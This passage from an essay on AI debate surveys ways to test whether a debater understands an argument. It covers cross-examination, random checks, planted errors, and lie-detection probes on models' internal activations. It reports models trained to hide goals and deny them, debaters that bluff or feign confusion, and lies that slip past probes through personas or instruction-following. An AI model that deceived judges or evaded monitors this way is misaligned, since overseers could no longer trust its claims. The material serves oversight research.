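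Demski considered hiding which debater had answered first, but noticed that this might fail if debaters could make psychological claims about each other. For example, a debater could claim that its opponent's answer looks like one chosen after reading the debater's own. He also suggested ending debates at random. If the chance of stopping is the same after every turn, no debater can save a false claim for a moment when it knows the opponent cannot reply.

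### Making it pay to concede

Demski developed a different scoring system in a follow-up post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The judge assesses each statement on its merits as it comes, without assuming that either debater is honest. A debater earns one point for a statement that seems to defeat the opponent's last one, and the opponent loses two points. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing earns nothing. The points add up over the debate, so a debater caught in one lie has no special reason to keep lying.

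Under these scores, a debater who convincingly but falsely claims to have found a flaw gains one point at once and loses two if the opponent then refutes the claim. Bluffing therefore raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of refutation is below 50%. With a one-point penalty, it would do so whenever there was any chance that the opponent would fail to answer or that the debate would end first. The penalty applies only when a claim is refuted, so it is a weak deterrent against "I have followed this proof", which an opponent usually cannot disprove.

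The post also discusses Vojtech Kovarik's argument that debate should remain zero-sum. Suppose a critic sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the critic's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The critic will speak up if confusion counts as a draw, but will stay silent if both debaters lose points for it. Demski's scores include no such penalty, but he accepts that they could lead debaters to give up too easily. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, he also conceded that he had given little argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring.

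Demski's proposed scoring would change how much weight a concession deserves. In a zero-sum debate, a critic that concedes gives up its chance of winning, so a concession is rare and strong evidence that the proposal under debate is right. Under Demski's scores, honest debaters concede as soon as they have no real objection, but debaters who distrust their opponents may also concede early to avoid repeatedly losing two points. A judge would need to know whether a debater conceded early for lack of an objection or out of distrust.

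## How to test whether a debater understands

A judge who doubts a debater's claim to understand can test it. Some tests need only another turn in the debate. Others need a saved copy of the debater, arguments whose errors the test's designer already knows, or access to the model's internal workings.

A debater can fail most of these tests on purpose. Wrong answers count against a debater that claims to have followed a proof, because it benefits from passing. But a debater that claims not to understand the question benefits from failing, so its wrong answers are weak evidence that it is confused. To expose feigned misunderstanding, the designer has to ask questions when the debater can't see why the answers matter, or use evidence the debater doesn't control.

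### Questions during the debate

The simplest test is to have a debater restate its opponent's argument. Researchers in formal argumentation write rules for dialogues between computer programs, and Andreas Xydis presents rules for this kind of restatement in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues. A speaker can ask "what did you understand?", and the listener must set out the argument it thought the speaker was making. The speaker then confirms or corrects that version.

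His example adapts a 1969 American court case. A policeman tells a suspect, "Your cousin confessed." He means that she told the police she was asleep, so she can't support the suspect's alibi. The suspect assumes she told them that he left her flat for a few minutes, so he replies that he was on the phone in the corridor of her building. The policeman can't see why the corridor matters until he asks what the suspect thought he meant.

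Having an argument's author judge a restatement of it works when both sides want to be understood. But a dishonest author can reject an accurate restatement as a misreading. A designer can guard against this by making the author write down what it meant before it sees the restatement. Xydis also lets a speaker end the dialogue instead of answering, which a debate should not allow.

Restatement is weak evidence of understanding, because the debater can simply reword the argument in front of it. Even a good explanation in the model's own words can mislead. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example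 and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when they judged whether an example fitted the concept, compared with half the time for guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one. If a model's misunderstandings follow a different pattern, a correct definition is not good evidence that it can do the same. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably fail less often. The study also had no human comparison group. Its figures are a poor guide to today's debaters, but they are a good reason to ask a debater for more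 than a definition.

A better test is to have the debater apply the argument to a new case. In the earlier debate about numbers up to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5, the proposer could have supported its claim that it "saw the point" by just repeating that multiples of 15 are on both lists. The judge could instead ask how many numbers are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 250 multiples of 4 and 166 multiples of 6, and the 83 multiples of 12 are on both lists, so the answer is 333. A proposer that has only learned to multiply the two numbers will subtract the 41 multiples of 24 and answer 375.

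A strong model could also reach 333 by counting, without having read its opponent's argument. The judge can tie the test to that argument by asking which step fails in the new case. The answer here is the step from "divisible by both numbers" to "divisible by their product", which holds for 3 and 5 but not for 4 and 6.

The judge must be able to grade the answers, so questions with a short list of options are better. A debater that guesses on five questions with four options each will get them all right about once in a thousand tries. A debater that passes can follow the argument now, but it may have worked the argument out only when the questions came. That matters a great deal if the debater claimed earlier to have checked the argument, but hardly at all if the judge just wants to know whether the argument is sound.

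### Cross-examination

Under the cross-examination rules of Barnes and colleagues, the questioner picks something its opponent wrote and questions a copy of the opponent saved just after it wrote that text. The question and the reply can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the exchange the questioner quotes.

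The designer can easily copy a language model by running it again on the transcript up to that point. If the debater reasoned in private before writing, the copy needs that reasoning too, because the reasoning may be the only record of what the debater meant.

The saved copy does not know which part of its argument the opponent will attack, so it cannot pick the meaning that suits the attack. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater had argued that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. Barnes and colleagues suggest asking the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. It has three possible replies:

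- **Only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over, which does not follow on this reading.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the premise that the displacement increases, which is false on this reading.
- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater can only rephrase the question or quote the evasive reply.

If different copies give different replies, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. The same method settled what "between 5 and 10" meant in the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater answered that the range left out 5, which showed that its count was false.

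In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer could verify in exponential time, given a proof that may be exponentially long. Suppose a dishonest debater lies about the result of an enormous computation. The computer's memory is too large to write out in the debate, so the debater can only describe it loosely at the start, middle and end of the computation. The honest debater tries to find which half contains the mistake, but the dishonest one can change what its descriptions mean after each challenge.

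The honest debater can ask saved copies of the dishonest debater for one bit of the computation's memory at one moment. If the copies answer consistently, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to the whole computation, and the honest debater can keep halving it until a single wrong step remains. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater can quote two conflicting answers. The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers and find errors in exponentially large objects. Cross-examination therefore deals with ambiguity but does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

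A designer could use the same idea to test for feigned misunderstanding. When the honest physics debater asked about ice of uneven density, the dishonest one asked what that meant. A copy of the dishonest debater saved after the first round, before anyone had raised the subject, would have had less reason to stall if asked whether ice can be denser in one place than in another. A plain "yes" would make the later confusion look suspicious, but it would not prove pretence, because the honest debater's question might have been unclear for some other reason.

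Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no success rate. They expect any strategy that defeats it to involve evasion. For example, a copy of the debater might say that a claim is "framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. They hope the honest debater can then quote this reply whenever the opponent uses the claim.

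If the questioner chooses which answer to show the judge, they can pick a careless one. An honest debater that answers carelessly 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one careless answer in ten attempts. The judge should therefore see all ten answers, or at least how many agreed.

Training could also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare the incentives to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they cannot communicate in secret. Any reasoning that helps a player match its teammate also helps the other team predict the move. Saved copies must similarly agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is the same model.

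Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed that people play in pairs. One member of each pair leaves the room. If one side suspects that the other has shifted an answer to suit the debate, the answerer's absent partner reads the transcript up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's absent partner then tries to pick out which answer came from the answerer's absent partner, and the challenge succeeds if that choice is correct. A reader objected that a blind guess is right half the time, so any pair with less than a 50% chance of winning should make a challenge. The team had not tested the method.

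A debater can pass cross-examination without understanding anything. If it has misread a definition, it may misread it the same way every time.

### Local checks with a known error rate

A judge can also test the argument itself piece by piece. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes how to do this when each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The judge first sets a tolerable risk of accepting a false claim, then rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the risk down to that level.

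Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time and the judge will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting one. A false claim passes four checks at most 6.3% of the time and five at most 3.1% of the time, so the judge needs five.

One check of this kind tests whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The judge picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the same list multiplied by C. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If an entry of C is wrong, flipping only the digit that multiplies it changes the difference between the two results. The results can therefore match for at most one of the digit's two values, so the check catches the error at least half the time.

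A person carrying out the checks will sometimes slip. If the checker is 98% reliable, a true claim passes all five checks about 90% of the time. In the worst case, where every slip lets a false claim through, the risk of accepting a false claim rises only from 3.1% to 3.5%. The method becomes impractical when each check is less likely to expose an error:

| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks needed for a 5% risk | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
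|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 305 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,056 | Practically zero |

The table assumes that the checker is right 98% of the time and that any mistake by the checker makes a true claim fail. An obfuscated argument with one bad step in a thousand falls in the last row. About 3,000 random checks would expose it, but a sound argument would almost never pass that many.

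*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the organiser checks requirements at random and misjudges one in ten, 332 checks must pass before the risk of accepting a schedule that breaks one requirement falls to 5%. Going through the list once would take only 100 checks. Random checks are worthwhile when an error affects a large share of what the judge might check, as in the multiplication test.

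The judge can ask follow-up questions between the random checks, but the answers add no evidence unless the judge knows how often such questions expose a false claim. No one has measured how reliably people carry out these checks. The paper's simulations used a second language model instead of a person, and that model did not follow the prescribed checks.

Passing these checks shows that a claim is probably true, but not that the debater understood it, since a lucky guess would pass as well. To test the claim "I have followed the proof", the judge could pick steps at random and ask the debater to justify each one. If the debater can justify only half of the steps, a judge who asks about five will find a gap about 97% of the time. If it can justify all but one step in a thousand, the judge will almost certainly miss the gap with five questions.

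### Planted errors

A designer can measure a critic's find rate by taking arguments that experts have confirmed, changing one step in each, and counting how often the critic names the changed step. The critic must name the step because a critic that called every argument flawed would otherwise score 100%. The designer can also include some unaltered arguments to measure how often the critic claims a flaw in a sound argument.

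The test needs a fairly large sample of planted errors. If a critic finds 60 of 100, its true find rate could be between about 50% and 70%. A critic that finds all 50 errors in a smaller test could still be missing about 6% of such errors. The designer also needs to measure the find rate separately for long and short arguments, since a critic that finds most errors in two pages may find few in two hundred pages.

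Critics may find planted errors more easily than natural ones. A planted error may clash with the rest of the argument, which was written for the original step. Designers also plant the errors they can think of, whereas a proposer's natural errors come from its blind spots, which a critic running on the same model probably shares.

The simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* give some indication that a judge accepts a debater's honest mistakes more often than wrong answers it was told to defend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 advanced science questions and told to defend a wrong answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, accepted 12 of these wrong answers (6%), and 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, its first answer was wrong 47 times, and Haiku accepted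 seven of those answers unchanged (15%).

With only 47 natural errors, the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet also probably made its natural errors on harder questions. On a more difficult exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's naturally wrong answers but only 25% of its right ones. These figures measure how often a judge accepted wrong answers, which is related to a find rate, but a judge can reject an answer without locating the error. They still suggest that a designer should treat a find rate from planted errors as an upper estimate until it has been compared with one from natural errors. To make that comparison possible, experts could mark the first wrong step in solutions that models got wrong on their own.

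A planted-error test doesn't distinguish a critic that missed an error from one that noticed it but didn't report it. Rewarding the critic for each error it names removes most of the reason to withhold one. Planted errors could also supply the true labels needed to train a critic to be right, but the designer would then need a new set of planted errors to test it.

### The same question with no side to defend

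A designer can also compare what a model says in a debate with what it says when nothing is at stake. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used this method to establish what models believed. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and if the model switched, they counted the new answer as a knowing falsehood.

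To test a claim of a flaw in the same way, the designer would show the argument to ten fresh copies of the critic, none with a side to defend, and ask each whether step four is sound. If all ten can explain why it is, the critic's claim to have found an error there looks doubtful. To test a claim of confusion, the designer would ask the fresh copies what the disputed question means.

A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. A critic told to look for flaws may search harder than a neutral reader and find one that all ten copies missed. The copies' answers may also change with the question's wording, as they did for more than half of the contested questions that Carro and colleagues asked. A match is also weak evidence, because training on a judge's verdicts changes the model's weights and may affect its neutral answers.

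The designer can also ask the debater whether it told the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight models that researchers had trained to conceal something, such as a hidden goal, and to deny it. After each denial they asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much probability the model gave to "No" compared with "Yes", rather than relying on its answer. For the median model, this measure ranked a false denial as more suspicious than an honest one 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their best probe of the models' internal activations did about as well. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which the judge in a debate would not normally see.

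### Private reasoning

Many models reason in private before they write, and a model may admit in this reasoning that what it is about to claim is false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user that it had no such information. A critic's reasoning could similarly show that it claimed an error without having found one.

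Cooney and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, the reasoning and the answers and asked it to identify the lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This score overstates how well the method works, because the team had kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

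Private reasoning is less useful for testing whether a debater checked an argument. If it contains no trace of a check, the debater may have skipped the check or done it without writing it down, which models are increasingly able to do. The reasoning also becomes less trustworthy if training rewards or punishes its content. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers of leading models have accidentally done this many times.

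### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model believes what it is saying. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues later found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

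Cooney and colleagues also tested this probe, a new probe trained on answers to "did you lie?", and a method based on unrelated questions. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On models that had learned to lie in training, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Debate training could produce this second kind of lie.

Newer probes do better in some settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 160,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it knew to be false. They tested one on a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers but gave them the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of those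 denials. The team suggests that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

The critic in a debate is also a role, so a model that takes on the critic's point of view may treat the claim that step four is wrong as true for as long as it plays the part. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to separate the personas' false statements from true ones.

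The team also found that many of these probes tracked something other than truth. In one test, a model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience to instructions would rate the wrong answer as more honest. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe the team designed passed all three. In a debate where a critic is told to argue that every solution is wrong, a false claim of a flaw follows the instructions, so a probe that tracks obedience may fail to flag it.

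A probe can have a high overall score but catch few lies when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using tools under pressure. The best probe ranked a deceptive case above an honest one 97.9% of the time, but caught only 56.8% of deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

| Probe and setting | Deceptive cases caught | False alarms |
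|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as published | At least 96% | 1% |
| The same probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% |
| *Telling FIBS*, business customers | 94% | 2% |
| *Telling FIBS*, free-tier customers | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% |

Even a low false-alarm rate matters if false claims are uncommon. If 50 out of 1,000 comprehension claims are false, a probe that catches 94% of them with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag 47 false claims and 19 honest ones. More than a quarter of its flags will be wrong.

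A designer could therefore use a probe to choose which claims to examine more closely. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave proposed something similar for training, using a lie detector to select which answers go to expensive, more reliable reviewers. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the idea on models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. But when the detector was trained on a different kind of data, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might have the same problem when used on debates.

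Lie detectors of this kind are built to detect statements the model believes to be false, so they may miss sincere mistakes, misleading questions and unchecked assertions.

None of these studies tested comprehension claims in a debate, so a designer would have to measure how often a probe catches false claims and how often it wrongly flags true ones in that setting. To create false claims, the designer could take arguments that ten neutral copies of a model had all judged sound and instruct the model to say it had found an error in them. The results of Cooney and colleagues suggest that a probe tuned on such instructed lies may miss many of the lies that a debater learns to tell in training.
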